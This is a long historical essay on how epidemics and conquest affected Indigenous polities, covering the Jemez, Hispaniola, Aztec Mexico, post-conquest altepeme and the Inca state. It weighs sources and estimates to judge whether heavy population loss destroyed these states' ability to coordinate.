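Liebmann, Farella and colleagues (2016), in *Native American depopulation, reforestation, and fire regimes in the Southwest United States*, estimated the losses of the Jemez, a Pueblo people of northern New Mexico, without using tribute lists. They mapped the ruins of 18 villages with lidar, which scans the ground from above with laser pulses and can detect walls under dense forest. They then calculated the volume of each building and developed a formula to convert the remains into a population. *New World devastation*, Harvard's account of the project, gives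 about 6,500 people at the start and fewer than 900 at the end, a fall of about 87 percent.

Swetnam, Farella and colleagues (2016), in *Multiscale perspectives of fire, climate and humans in western North America*, used trees now growing on the ruins to estimate when the villages emptied. A tree cannot take root in a street that people use every day, so the innermost ring of the oldest tree gives a date by which the villagers had gone. Many of these trees began to grow between 1630 and 1650. Fire scars in older trees point to a similar date. Fires in the area were small until about 1620, because fields and cleared ground stopped them from spreading, and became much more extensive afterwards. The researchers also used pottery, surviving roof timbers and written documents to date the villages.

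Europeans first reached the region in 1539, but the large decline came only after Franciscan priests founded missions among the Jemez in the 1620s. Eighty years of occasional contact did much less harm than a few decades of living beside a mission. This timing was a surprise because many scholars had supposed that disease spread rapidly after first contact, often ahead of the Europeans themselves.

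The result also changes little if the starting number is somewhat wrong. Swetnam and colleagues put the area's earlier population at 5,000 to 8,000. With 900 survivors, the loss would be 82 percent at the lower figure and 89 percent at the higher one, a far narrower range than in Mexico.

Trees show when people left a village but not where they went, and some may have moved to the missions or joined other peoples. Matthew Liebmann told Harvard that about 87 percent of the population "died", whereas the paper claims only a decline. Harvard's account ends the decline in 1680, while SMU (Southern Methodist University, where one of the authors works) gives fewer than 900 people in the 1690s. The Pueblo Revolt against Spanish rule began in 1680, so the later count may include losses from the fighting. If the decline ended in 1680, it averaged about 3.3 percent a year, which is fast for a population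 but slow enough for people to fill most offices again.

### Losses that exist mainly on paper

A government counts the people it can reach, so its totals fall when it reaches fewer of them. In 1564 Spanish officials more than doubled the tribute of Acatlán, a town in the diocese of Tlaxcala, from 500 pesos to 1,216 pesos plus a quantity of maize. Many of the inhabitants left, the town petitioned for relief, and by 1566 the demand had fallen to 1,048 pesos and less maize. Someone who estimated Acatlán's population from its tribute would see it shrink by about a seventh in two years, although Calderón Fernández and Sánchez Santiró do not connect the reduction with an epidemic. Tribute totals also hid some of the real decline, because officials in the 1560s began to tax previously exempt groups.

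China's census of AD 157, under the Han dynasty, recorded about 56 million people. The census of 280, after the dynasty had fallen and a new one had reunited the country, recorded about 16 million, 71 percent fewer. War, famine and epidemics killed a great many people in between. But others had fled or placed themselves under powerful landowners who kept them off the registers, so the real fall was probably a good deal smaller.

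Such a census is poor evidence about population, but it is good evidence about power because a state that cannot find its taxpayers has lost some of its ability to collect from them. If a historian infers population from tribute and then uses the same tribute to measure power, the two fall by the same share and the exponent comes out as 1, whatever happened. Cook and Borah's early figures therefore cannot show whether revenue kept pace with population. Testing that requires a population count from a separate source, as in the Jemez study.

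### The cases that go missing

Even accurate numbers can mislead if they come from unusual cases. The historian Cecilia Rabell pointed out that Mexican towns that had lost many people had the strongest reason to ask for a new assessment, so the revised lists contain too many of them. Cook and Borah based their estimate for 1605 on a small sample of towns that had shrunk so much that the Spaniards merged them into larger ones.

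The same thing happens with whole peoples. Most of the detailed counts come from colonial governments, which counted the people they ruled. Suppose 100 peoples each lost 90 percent of their population, and half were conquered while half stayed independent. If good records exist for 40 of the conquered peoples but only 5 of the independent ones, a survey of those records will show that 89 percent were conquered, when the true share was 50 percent. This bias makes heavy losses look more likely to end a people's independence than they were, which favours Barnett's argument.

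Peoples who disappeared altogether produce the opposite bias, because a survey of documented peoples will miss some of the worst collapses. Pomar wrote that many of the smaller settlements once subject to Texcoco no longer existed, but his remark does not show how their leaders had tried to hold them together. Where a polity broke up completely and its survivors joined their neighbours, there may have been no ruler left to petition a court and no scribe to record the collapse.

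## Hispaniola and Mexico: conquest before most of the deaths

The collapse on Hispaniola, now Haiti and the Dominican Republic, went almost unrecorded. When Columbus arrived in 1492, the Taíno people lived there under many chiefs, a few of whom ruled large territories. By the 1520s the chiefdoms and nearly all the people were gone. Barnett's view would predict an outcome like this, but not the order in which it happened. Spaniards had destroyed the chiefdoms by about 1504, and most historians date the island's first smallpox epidemic to 1518.

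The Spanish conquered Hispaniola largely by attacking its chiefs. They captured Caonabo, one of the most powerful, in the mid-1490s. In 1503 Governor Nicolás de Ovando's men trapped dozens of chiefs in a house in the western region of Jaragua and burned them to death. They then hanged Anacaona, who ruled the region. Ovando divided the surviving islanders among the colonists as forced labourers, and many men spent much of the year at gold mines far from their fields and families.

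The damage this did depended on how many Taíno there were. In *Las múltiples causas de la catástrofe*, the demographer Livi Bacci (2003) worked through an example for 1502, when Ovando's fleet brought the number of colonists to about 3,000. He assumed 150,000 Taíno who grew only what they ate, colonists who each consumed three times as much as a Taíno, and 12,000 men in the mines whom others had to feed. He calculated that supporting the colonists and the mines took 36 percent of everyone else's food. His formula seems to count some of the food twice, and tracing the rations from growers to eaters gives a figure nearer 18 percent. That is still severe for people with no surplus. With ten times as many Taíno, the share would have been under 2 percent.

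Estimates of Hispaniola's population before 1492 run from 60,000 to 8 million, as McCaa (1994) notes in *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe in the Conquest*. Fernandes, Sirak and colleagues (2021), in *A genetic history of the pre-contact Caribbean*, used DNA instead of the chronicles to estimate population size. They compared the X chromosomes of pairs of men who were buried before the Spaniards came and were not close relatives, looking for long identical stretches. Two men share such a stretch when both inherited it from a fairly recent common ancestor, which happens more often in a small population. The rate of sharing implied an effective population of 1,530 to 8,150 for Hispaniola and Puerto Rico together. An effective population is the size of an idealised breeding population that would produce the same pattern, and the actual population is typically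 three times as large and at most about ten times. The Florida Museum gives the result as about 10,000 to 50,000 people on the two islands.

A Spanish count of 1514 listed about 26,000 Indigenous labourers and dependants on Hispaniola alone, after twenty years of war, hunger and overwork. Some were captives from other islands, but even allowing for them, the count is hard to reconcile with the lower part of that range. Either the original population was near the top of the genetic range and the loss by 1514 was much less than 90 percent, or the genetic method gives too low a figure. The starting population is therefore too uncertain to use in calculating a scaling exponent.

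Disease may also have arrived before 1518. *The Earliest American Epidemic* (2016) proposes an outbreak of influenza in 1493, and the historian Noble David Cook (2002) suggests that smallpox may have come with Columbus's second voyage. An early epidemic would have weakened the chiefdoms, but their fall can be explained without one. The smallpox outbreak of December 1518 killed a third of the remaining Taíno by the following May, according to Indigenous Mexico's *Smallpox Comes to the Americas (1507-1524)*.

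In 1519 Enriquillo, a Taíno chief educated by Franciscan friars, left his Spanish master and led a group of followers into the Bahoruco mountains. They hid their farms, posted lookouts and beat off one expedition after another. In 1533 the Spanish crown made peace with him, recognised his people's freedom and let them settle in a town of their own. The Taíno had just lost a third of their remaining number, but these few hundred survivors still followed a leader, fed themselves and negotiated a treaty. A band of that size is much easier to run than a chiefdom, and the mountains made it hard to attack. Still, the revolt suggests that the Taíno could act together once they were out of reach of the colonists who had split up their communities.

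### Who gave orders in Mexico, 1519 to 1521

In Mexico an epidemic struck in the middle of the war, so the exact order of events matters more. Cortés anchored off the Gulf coast on 22 April 1519. The Aztec empire was an alliance of three cities, dominated by Tenochtitlan, the city of the Mexica people, which Moctezuma ruled. The alliance collected tribute from many subject city-states. Each was an *altepetl* (plural *altepeme*), with its own ruler, land and tribute duties, and most had kept their ruling families when the Aztecs conquered them. A subject altepetl could therefore change sides without first building a government.

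Cempoala, near the coast, stopped paying tribute to the Aztecs within months of Cortés's landing, with his encouragement. Tlaxcala, an independent confederation that the Aztecs had fought for generations, attacked the Spaniards in September 1519, failed to beat them and then became their ally. Smallpox did not reach the mainland until the following spring.

On 8 November Cortés entered Tenochtitlan as a guest, and about a week later, by his own account, he took Moctezuma prisoner. Moctezuma kept issuing orders from the Spaniards' quarters, and his officials still carried them out. When Cacama, the ruler of Texcoco, planned an attack on the Spaniards early in 1520, Moctezuma helped have him seized. The historian Matthew Restall, in *When Montezuma Met Cortés* (2018), doubts that Moctezuma was a captive in these months. The chain of command was intact in either case, and Cortés was using it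 if his account is true.

In May 1520 Cortés lost the ability to rule through Moctezuma. He had gone to the coast to confront Pánfilo de Narváez, whom the governor of Cuba had sent to arrest him. In his absence his deputy, Pedro de Alvarado, attacked the crowd at the festival of Toxcatl and killed a large number of nobles and warriors. The people of the city rose against the Spaniards, and when Moctezuma appealed for calm, they no longer obeyed him. Cortés came back in June and released Moctezuma's brother Cuitláhuac to get the market reopened, but Cuitláhuac took command of the fighting. Moctezuma died in the last days of June, either from stones thrown by his own people or at the hands of the Spaniards. On the night of 30 June the Mexica drove the invaders out and nearly destroyed them. They organised this victory after losing many of their leading men and then their ruler in about six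 weeks.

Cuitláhuac spent the following months trying to unite the native states against the Spaniards, who had retreated to Tlaxcala. Smallpox, which had arrived with Narváez's expedition, reached Tlaxcala by about September and Tenochtitlan in September or October. Cuitláhuac died of it around the start of December, and his young kinsman Cuauhtémoc succeeded him.

Cortés returned to the Valley of Mexico around the new year and entered Texcoco without a fight. Through the spring he won over or defeated the other cities around the lake, one at a time. The siege of Tenochtitlan began in late May 1521. Cuauhtémoc's forces fought for eleven weeks with their fresh water cut off and food running out. At the end of June they lured a Spanish column into a trap on a causeway and captured more than fifty men. The fighting stopped on 13 August, when the besiegers caught Cuauhtémoc in a canoe.

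Barnett relied on an account in which Cortés returned to find the Aztec chain of command in ruins. That account is difficult to reconcile with the siege. The defenders were starving, but they coordinated an ambush in the second month and stopped fighting when they lost their ruler, so they were still under someone's command.

### How many died in 1520, and who replaced them

The historian Francis Brooks argued that the epidemic of 1520 was mild, with some deaths and little further effect. A history attributed to the friar Motolinía reports that more than half the people died in most provinces. McCaa checked both claims against the Spanish and Nahuatl sources. He found that the history with the higher figure is a careless abridgement of Motolinía's own work, which reports that half died in some provinces and a little less in others. Bernardino Vázquez de Tapia, who had fought in the siege,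 put the deaths at more than a quarter. McCaa concluded that the true share was between a tenth and a half, perhaps near the middle of that range.

If the empire lost 30 percent of its people, the middle figure, the exponent would have to be about 6.5 for it to have kept only a tenth of its power. With an exponent of 3, it would have kept about a third.

Some of those deaths came from a lack of nursing, as one would expect in a virgin-soil epidemic. McCaa cites a Hopi epidemic in 1898–99 in which 24 of the 421 infected people who accepted care died (6 percent), while a settlement half that size refused care and lost 163 people (74 percent). The two groups may have differed in other ways, but the gap is so wide that a breakdown in nursing could account for a large part of the deaths in 1520.

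The sources disagree about whether smallpox killed leaders in particular. Sahagún, the friar who compiled the largest Nahuatl account of the war, later wrote that many leaders and veteran soldiers died of it. Vázquez de Tapia agreed, and he is a fairly good witness because he was petitioning the crown for a reward and so had no reason to credit smallpox with his victory. Motolinía, however, thought that the epidemic killed mainly children and the poor, and that the lords died because of the siege.

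Rulers died on both sides. Besides Cuitláhuac, the dead included several lords of Chalco, two of whom had ruled for over thirty years, and two successive rulers of Cuauhtitlan. The Spaniards lost Maxixcatzin of Tlaxcala, who had persuaded his people to stand by them after the defeat of June 1520.

The offices did not stay empty for long. Cuitláhuac was leading the Mexica in battle by the time Moctezuma died, although he seems not to have been formally installed until September. After Cuitláhuac died, Cuauhtémoc was in charge well before the siege. Cortés wrote to the emperor in 1522 that many chiefs among his allies had also died, and that their people had asked him to choose successors. He was explaining why he had appointed native rulers without royal authority, so he may have exaggerated how often they asked. But if the claim is even partly true, the allied states filled their posts quickly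 and lost some of their independence by letting Cortés choose their rulers.

A new ruler also did not fully inherit his predecessor's authority over subject towns. McCaa points out that a new Mexica ruler normally secured their obedience by leading campaigns against them. Cuauhtémoc came to power weeks before Cortés returned and had no time to do this, so the empire managed to replace its ruler but had trouble getting distant towns to obey him.

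### Disease or allies

The argument that disease decided the war rests mostly on when the epidemic struck. In July 1520 the Mexica had beaten the Spaniards and had a capable new ruler, Cuitláhuac, who was gathering support. Smallpox killed him, kept his warriors in bed for two months and gave Cortés time to rest, receive reinforcements and start building the ships that later blockaded the lake. The Nahuatl account that Sahagún collected describes the Mexica warriors as greatly weakened. Bernal Díaz, who marched with Cortés, thought the Spaniards entered Texcoco unopposed partly because many of its warriors were still recovering. Without smallpox, Cuitláhuac might have attacked Tlaxcala that autumn and finished the war.

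But the disease struck Tlaxcala and Chalco too. If Indigenous people on both sides lost 30 percent of their number and power fell in proportion, the balance between them stayed the same, and the immune Spaniards' power relative to theirs rose by only 43 percent. If power instead fell with the cube of population (an exponent of 3), the Spaniards' relative power would have nearly tripled. About 900 Spaniards took part in the siege alongside tens of thousands of Indigenous soldiers, so the change in Spanish power matters less than why so many Indigenous soldiers fought with them.

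In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), Restall argued that the Spaniards' accounts had made the role of these allies nearly invisible. Laura Matthew and Michel Oudijk's collection *Indian Conquistadors* (2007) added records from the allies' own communities, in which Tlaxcalans and others describe themselves as conquerors and ask for the privileges that went with it. The allies supplied most of the soldiers, along with the porters, food and local knowledge, and many went on to fight in Guatemala and elsewhere after the fall of Tenochtitlan. On this view, the war of 1521 was largely a revolt by the empire's subjects and neighbours, in which a small Spanish force gave them a common leader.

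Kokotajlo's test was whether those people would have joined the Spaniards without the epidemic. Cempoala and Tlaxcala did join without it. Tlaxcala is the stronger case, because it kept the alliance in the summer of 1520, when the Spaniards were a few hundred wounded men and the Mexica were urging every native state to turn on them. Desperation caused by disease cannot explain that decision, since smallpox was only then approaching Tlaxcala.

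The epidemic's role is less clear for Texcoco and Chalco, which changed sides after it, when Tenochtitlan looked weak and some of their own lords had died. Both also had older reasons. A disputed succession had divided Texcoco's royal family since 1515, and Chalco had resented Aztec rule since its conquest in the 1460s. The epidemic may well have determined when they changed sides, but it is less likely to have caused their grievances.

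The Spaniards' allies seem to have been necessary for the empire's fall. Smallpox seems to have been a serious blow, and without it the Spaniards might have lost the war in 1520. The subject states that left the empire did so under their own lords and with their own troops, so they changed allegiance rather than losing the ability to coordinate. Tenochtitlan kept control of what remained until the end. This evidence gives little support for a high exponent. It is also of little use for judging the effects of a 90 percent loss, because the empire fell when perhaps 30 percent of the people had died, before the later epidemics.

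### The altepetl after the conquest

The local states survived. Charles Gibson showed in *The Aztecs Under Spanish Rule* (1964) that the empire's highest level disappeared almost at once while the communities beneath it persisted. James Lockhart, in *The Nahuas After the Conquest* (1992), used documents Nahuas wrote in their own language to show how far the altepetl, or local state, shaped the new order. The Spaniards drew the boundaries of encomiendas and parishes around existing altepeme, and from the mid-sixteenth century they recognised town councils in which local nobles held most of the seats. Those councils collected tribute, organised labour and looked after community land.

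They did this through two more great epidemics. Sahagún considered the one that began in 1545 the deadliest, and claimed to have buried 10,000 people in the district of Tlatelolco. The Tlaxcalan chronicler Diego Muñoz Camargo thought the epidemic of 1520 was the worst, and that fewer had died in 1576 because many survived with remedies that Spaniards and clergy provided. The disease of 1545 and 1576, which Nahuatl speakers called *cocoliztli*, remains unidentified. *Pandemic Spikes and Broken Spears* (Diaz-Cayeros, Espinosa-Balbuena and Jha, 2022) discusses two candidates, a salmonella infection and a haemorrhagic fever that may have existed in Mexico before Europeans arrived. If it was the native fever, the worst epidemics of the century were not virgin-soil epidemics in the strict sense, and drought, hunger and forced labour probably explain more of the deaths.

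People also learned from each outbreak. Motolinía wrote that when measles arrived in 1531, there was enough warning to tell people not to bathe or use other harmful remedies, and fewer died than in 1520. Native communities founded their own hospitals and ran them with some independence from the Spaniards.

Tlaxcala left the fullest record. It had four ruling houses before the conquest, and it kept the four-part division afterwards under a council. The council's Nahuatl minutes survive from 1547, just after the second great epidemic. Tlaxcala paid less tribute than other provinces as a reward for its alliance. In 1591, after the third epidemic, it negotiated terms with the viceroy and sent about 400 families to settle the northern frontier. It could not have chosen, equipped and sent them if its ability to coordinate had collapsed.

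Other communities went to court. In the 1550s the altepetl of Tepetlaoztoc, in the old kingdom of Texcoco (Stanford FSI, *Colonialism, Epidemics, and Resilience*, 2025), produced a painted record of what its encomenderos had taken, as evidence in a suit against them. Many others sued over land, boundaries and tribute. A lawsuit is good evidence of coordination, since a community has to agree on a complaint, pay for it and send people to argue it for years. It is also a sign of lost power, because before 1519 Tepetlaoztoc's ruler would have taken such a quarrel to a court in Texcoco rather than ask a foreign king to limit what a private individual could take.

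The structure of the altepetl, as Lockhart describes it, may explain some of this durability. It consisted of several roughly equal parts, each with its own land and leader, which took turns at shared duties. If one part shrank or lost its leader, the others could carry on. Later in the colonial period, many parts broke away and petitioned for recognition as separate towns. This reduced the power of the old centres, but the parts that left already had officers and land.

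### A study of 1,093 settlements

Communities that left lawsuits and minutes are probably the ones that coped best. Diaz-Cayeros and colleagues reduced this problem by starting from the *Suma de Visitas* of 1548, a survey in which Spanish officials recorded the households of tribute-paying towns. They located the towns, added places from other early sources to reach 1,093 settlements, and looked for the same places in records from about 1570, 1646 and 1790. The last column below is their population total divided by the number of settlements still listed.

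| Year | Settlements listed | Average population, counting all 1,093 | Average population, listed settlements only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1548 | 1,093 | 2,377 | 2,377 |
| 1570 | 813 | 430 | 578 |
| 1646 | 819 | 128 | 171 |
| 1790 | 697 | 712 | 1,117 |

Between 1548 and 1646 the average population fell by 95 percent, while the number of settlements fell by 25 percent. By 1790, 36 percent of the settlements had disappeared and 13 percent were larger than they had been in 1548. If losing nine-tenths of its people usually dissolved a community, far more settlements would have disappeared by 1646.

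But the population figures are too low. Where a record named a town but gave no number, the researchers entered a population of one. Texcoco, the largest settlement in the sample, had 64,589 people in 1548 and 12,658 in 1570, but it counts as one person in the 1646 average because that year's record gives no number. Their 1570 total for the whole historic core of Mexico is under half a million, while Cook and Borah estimated 2.65 million for central Mexico in 1568. The two areas differ somewhat, but the later records evidently miss many people. The real decline was severe but probably well short of 95 percent.

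A settlement's presence on a list is also an imperfect sign that it survived. More settlements appear in 1646 than in 1570, so the 1570 list had missed some. Spanish officials also moved scattered villagers into larger towns, so a settlement could disappear while its people lived on elsewhere, or keep its name after newcomers had replaced them. The series begins in 1548, so it omits every community that had already disappeared in the war or the first two epidemics.

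The researchers mainly asked why some settlements lasted when their neighbours did not. They expected communities to do better if they made something that Europeans wanted and that was hard to seize, hard to produce elsewhere and hard to make with forced labour. Cochineal, a red dye made from an insect that Indigenous farmers had domesticated, met all these conditions. The insects are so delicate that Spanish attempts at plantations failed. Cacao was also in demand, but growers could plant it in other colonies. Spaniards could seize gold mines and force people to work in them. They had little interest in the quetzal feathers that the Aztec court had prized.

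The researchers used Aztec tribute records to identify which settlements had produced each good before the conquest. They compared these settlements with others of similar size in 1548, adjusting for climate, distance from the coast and from Tenochtitlan, and how well local conditions suited various diseases. Settlements that had produced cochineal were 13 percentage points more likely to still exist in 1790, when the average settlement had a 64 percent chance of having survived. Their risk of disappearing in any given year was about one-fifth that of comparable settlements. Settlements that had produced quetzal feathers disappeared sooner than others, and those that had produced cacao or gold had no more people than comparable settlements by 1790.

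Geography accounts for much of the cochineal towns' advantage in survival. The advantage fell from 41 points to 13 after adjusting for location and climate, because cochineal grew in dry highlands, where more people survived anyway. *Indian Population Patterns in Colonial Spanish America* reports Cook and Borah's finding that between 1532 and 1608 the population of central Mexico fell to one twenty-sixth of its earlier size on the coast and one thirteenth on the plateau. The remaining 13-point advantage is based on fewer than eighty cochineal settlements. Allowing for similarities between neighbouring places weakens the statistical evidence for this advantage but doesn't make the estimate smaller.

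The paper also reports that cochineal towns had populations 1.7 times as large in 1790. This seems to be a misreading of the result, because 1.7 is a difference on a scale that works like a logarithm and would correspond to a ratio of more than five. Neither ratio is reliable, because the calculation also includes towns with no people left.

*Surviving the Conquest* (2022), a shorter account, suggests that encomenderos left cochineal towns more autonomy because forcing people to produce the dye was unprofitable, and that this autonomy helped the towns respond to epidemics. This is plausible, but the study does not measure autonomy, and towns with a valuable export may simply have been better fed. The same account attributes part of the destruction on the coast to slaving by the conquistador Nuño de Guzmán. Both observations suggest that treatment under Spanish rule strongly influenced which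 communities lasted.

The record of the local communities fits Kokotajlo's position much better than Barnett's. Over about a century, many altepeme lost most of their people, possibly nine-tenths, and kept choosing officers, collecting tribute and acting together. But they had time to refill their offices between epidemics, and they no longer had to defend themselves, because the Spanish state kept their neighbours from attacking them and gave them a court to appeal to. We therefore can't tell from Mexico after 1521 whether an altepetl with a tenth of its people could have held off an enemy by itself.

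## The Inca state: epidemic, civil war and forty years of resistance

Smallpox struck Mexico in the middle of the war, but it may have reached Peru several years before the Spaniards invaded. If so, the Inca empire is a better test of what an epidemic does to a state, because the state had time to recover or break down before the conquerors arrived. The empire ran for about 3,500 kilometres along the Andes, from southern Colombia to Chile. Roads and storehouses connected its provinces, and officials kept accounts on *quipus*, sets of knotted cords. The emperor Huayna Capac spent much of his reign campaigning in what is now Ecuador, far from the capital at Cuzco. He died in the north between 1524 and 1528, and his chosen heir, Ninan Cuyochi, died at about the same time. Within a few years two of his other sons, Huáscar and Atahualpa, were at war.

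### Did smallpox kill Huayna Capac?

The historian Noble David Cook sets out the usual account of how an infection could have travelled south to the Andes ahead of any European in *El impacto de las enfermedades en el mundo andino del siglo XVI* (1999). Spaniards had settled on the isthmus of Panama by 1514, and Andean traders sailed the Pacific coast on rafts that could carry twenty people or more. The Andes had no alphabetic writing, so the account relies on what people later told the Spaniards.

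| Account | Date | Huayna Capac's last illness |
|---|---|---|
| Quipu-keepers questioned by a Spanish governor | early 1540s | smallpox |
| Juan de Betanzos, husband of an Inca princess | early 1550s | loss of reason, with "scabies and leprosy" |
| Pedro de Cieza de León | early 1550s | smallpox |
| Pedro Pizarro, who took part in the conquest | about 1571 | smallpox |
| Pedro Sarmiento de Gamboa | 1572 | fevers, though others said smallpox and measles |
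| Miguel Cabello de Balboa | about 1586 | fevers |
| Garcilaso de la Vega, son of an Inca mother | 1609 | chills and fever after bathing in a lake |

Cook thinks Betanzos was translating Quechua words for a disease that looked like smallpox. He also suspects that Garcilaso left smallpox out because it was an ugly death for a glorious king. But he grants that some of these writers borrowed heavily from one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Sarmiento and Cabello both report that a pestilence in Cuzco had already killed its two governors, the emperor's uncle and brother. Cook asks why other early accounts omit the Cuzco outbreak.

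*Why Blame Smallpox?* (McCaa, Nimlos and Hampe Martínez, 2013) calls the documentary evidence for smallpox in the region before 1558 "both thin and contradictory". A broad range of sources describe Mexico's first outbreak and Cuitláhuac's death from it, but the sources for Peru are mostly brief remarks in chronicles, few of which say plainly that Huayna Capac died of smallpox. The quipu-keepers' testimony is the earliest and clearest statement in the table, but it survives only in a document from 1608. Spaniards found the emperor's mummy in 1559 and later displayed it in Lima, and no surviving description of it mentions pockmarks. This is weak evidence against smallpox, since the descriptions are short and he had been dead for over thirty years.

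The physician Oscar Pamo Reyna reaches a similar conclusion from the symptoms. In *Algunas consideraciones médicas sobre las crónicas del Perú*, he finds no concrete evidence that smallpox killed Huayna Capac, although he accepts that epidemics killed many Andeans. No Spaniard was at the deathbed, and the chroniclers heard about it years afterwards. Pamo Reyna thinks none of them describes an illness that a doctor could recognise as smallpox. They started from the name of a disease, and the names included smallpox, palsy and leprosy, while one chronicler wrote that the emperor died of grief.

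In 2026 geneticists reported smallpox DNA in the bones of two of thirteen people from an Inca-period cemetery in northern Chile, according to CIDRAP's *Telltale DNA*. The two died between the late 1400s and the early 1600s (The New York Times, 2026), so they may have caught the disease before Pizarro came or decades after his death. The find shows that smallpox reached remote Andean communities early in the colonial period, but it does not settle the dispute about the 1520s.

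*Demographic Collapse of Native Peoples* (1993) treats the arrival of smallpox in the Andes before Pizarro as well documented, which now looks too confident. An epidemic in the 1520s is still likely, because several accounts describe widespread deaths and they can't all have copied Sarmiento. Smallpox is a reasonable guess at the cause.

The number of deaths is even less certain. Cook puts the toll at 30 to 50 percent of the Andean population. Nobody counted the population or the deaths in the 1520s, so he presumably based the range on smallpox epidemics elsewhere. Cieza wrote that more than 200,000 people died, which is about 2 percent of the nine million people Cook estimated for Peru in an earlier book, though Cieza may have meant only the northern provinces. Excavators have not found the millions of bodies that a collapse on this scale implies, which the bioarchaeologist Khrystyne Tschinkel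 described to CIDRAP as a puzzle. The Chilean strain may also have been milder than later smallpox, although people with no immunity could still have died of it in large numbers. The toll before 1532 could have been anywhere from a few percent to half of the population. Even half is below the 60 to 90 percent that Barnett gave for the Inca in 2020.

### From two deaths to a civil war

In Sarmiento's version, the dying emperor Huayna Capac chose Ninan Cuyochi to succeed him if the omens favoured him and Huáscar if they did not. The priests killed a llama and examined its lungs, and the signs were bad for both sons. When the nobles went back to ask for another name, the emperor was dead. The steward of the Sun cult set out to tell Ninan Cuyochi that he was emperor and found that he had died too.

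Huáscar took the throne in Cuzco. Atahualpa stayed in the north with the army his father had led there for years, including its best generals. The brothers kept the peace for a time, but war broke out around 1529.

The deaths of two men were enough to cause this dispute. If disease killed them both, that is some evidence of a severe outbreak. An epidemic that kills 40 percent of adults at random has a 16 percent chance of killing both a particular father and his son, compared with 0.25 percent for one that kills 5 percent. But the two men lived among courtiers, messengers and soldiers, who spread infection easily, so their deaths are better evidence of conditions around the northern court than in villages a thousand kilometres to the south.

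The Inca had also fought over the throne before European diseases arrived. An emperor was supposed to choose an able son, not necessarily the eldest, and the sons he passed over often had powerful relatives on their mothers' side. Each dead emperor's kin group kept his lands and servants, so a new ruler had to deal with several rich families that might prefer someone else. Pachacuti, who began the great expansion around 1438, had pushed aside the brother whom their father favoured. Huayna Capac became emperor as a boy in about 1493. One faction backed a half-brother, and then the boy's regent plotted to replace him, until an uncle had the regent killed. These stories come from the families that won, so the details are doubtful, but contested successions were clearly common.

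The conflict of 1529 was much larger because one claimant already had a veteran army. An early death from a fall or an ordinary fever could have had the same result. So disease may well have started the civil war without killing enough people to weaken the empire as a whole.

The Inca state handled succession badly, and for several years two men claimed the same provinces. It did much better at joint action. Atahualpa's generals Quizquiz and Chalcuchima marched more than 1,500 kilometres from the north to Cuzco, beating one army after another on the way. Huáscar raised a new force after each defeat until they captured him outside the capital in 1532. If half the population had died a few years earlier, both sides must have found new officers and still kept their supplies moving.

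The war still did serious damage. Atahualpa's troops destroyed the northern city of Tomebamba and massacred many of the Cañari people around it, and his generals killed much of Huáscar's family. Pizarro met an empire in which half the nobility hated the ruler. Disease may therefore have helped the Spaniards a great deal by setting off the fight over the succession, even if the chain of command on each side still worked.

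### Cajamarca

Atahualpa was camped with his army near the highland town of Cajamarca when Pizarro arrived on 15 November 1532 with 168 men, 62 of them on horseback. Pizarro's brother Hernando put the Inca army at 40,000. Another of the Spaniards, Cristóbal de Mena, wrote that Hernando had said this to keep up their courage and that the true number was over 80,000. Both figures were guesses by frightened men, but even by the lower one the Inca army outnumbered the Spaniards by about 240 to 1.

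Atahualpa came to meet the Spaniards because he felt safe. His generals had just won the civil war, and an envoy who had visited the Spaniards on their march had told him that they were few and not very dangerous. By his own later account, Atahualpa meant to capture them, breed their horses, sacrifice some of the men and castrate the rest to serve in his household. The next afternoon he entered the town square with some 5,000 or 6,000 attendants, most of them unarmed, and left the main army outside. The Spaniards were hiding in the buildings around the square. They charged on horseback and fired their few guns. Without losing a man, they killed at least 2,000 people and seized the emperor, much as Cortés had seized Moctezuma.

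The epidemic seems unlikely to have affected Atahualpa's capture at Cajamarca. With twice as many subjects, he would have had even more reason to enter the square. A larger army might have made a difference afterwards if it had attacked to free him, but the army he had was already large enough to try.

Atahualpa's forces did not attack the Spaniards because he told them not to. For the next eight months he ran the empire from a guarded room. He promised to fill the room once with gold and twice with silver, and porters brought about 6 tonnes of gold and 12 of silver from as far away as Cuzco. Three Spaniards travelled to the capital under his protection and stripped the gold from its main temple while Quizquiz's army looked on. Hernando Pizarro persuaded Chalcuchima, who commanded another army at Jauja, to come to Cajamarca, where the Spaniards held him as well. Huáscar's guards killed Huáscar,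 probably on Atahualpa's orders.

Officials hundreds of kilometres away obeyed Atahualpa's orders while he was a prisoner, even though they lost a great deal by doing so. This is very strong evidence that the state could still command obedience at a distance. The ransom also shows that it could still collect and transport goods on a large scale, although stripping temples is easier than raising a yearly tax. By capturing Atahualpa, Pizarro had gained control of a working chain of command, which he was using against the Incas.

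Some of the obedience may have been caution, because the generals had reason to fear that the Spaniards would kill Atahualpa if they attacked. People who had supported Huáscar were also glad to see his enemy captive. The strain showed when Rumiñahui, the general who had commanded the troops outside Cajamarca, withdrew to Quito and took power there for himself. He no longer obeyed the centre, but he still controlled an army and a province and could give them orders.

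The Spaniards executed Atahualpa in July 1533 and chose a new emperor, who died within months. They then marched on Cuzco and crowned Manco Inca, a young half-brother of Huáscar and Atahualpa. Many people around the capital welcomed them as allies against Quizquiz, as did the Cañari and the Huanca of the Jauja valley. Kokotajlo's test is whether such allies would have joined without the disease, and the answer here is mixed. The Huanca, whom the Inca had conquered two generations earlier, resented Inca rule before any epidemic. The Cañari were avenging a massacre in a civil war that might not have happened if Huayna Capac had lived.

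### Manco Inca's war

Manco worked with the Spaniards for about two years, while they robbed him and at one point put him in chains. In April 1536 he left Cuzco on the pretext of attending a ceremony, promising to fetch a golden statue. By early May his army had surrounded the city. About 190 Spaniards were inside, with hundreds or thousands of native allies.

Estimates of the army besieging Cuzco range from about 40,000 to 200,000 men. The highest come from the besieged, who could not count their enemies and later asked the crown to reward their courage. We can roughly check these figures against the food an army would have needed. If each man ate 0.7 kilograms of maize a day, 100,000 men needed 70 tonnes a day, or more than 2,000 llama loads of 30 kilograms each. The storehouses around Cuzco might have supplied that for a few weeks. Because the siege lasted months, a figure nearer the low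 end is more plausible, though the army was perhaps larger at the start.

Even 40,000 men would be a striking number after a civil war, a foreign occupation and, if Cook is right, two epidemics. Manco had to plan the uprising in secret while Spaniards lived in the capital, call up men from many provinces and time their arrival. His men set fire to the city's thatched roofs with heated slingstones and occupied the fortress above it. His general Quizo Yupanqui trapped and destroyed several relief columns in the mountain passes, then attacked Lima in August and died leading the assault. If the empire had lost the ability to coordinate in the 1520s, its leaders could hardly have organised a war on two fronts in 1536.

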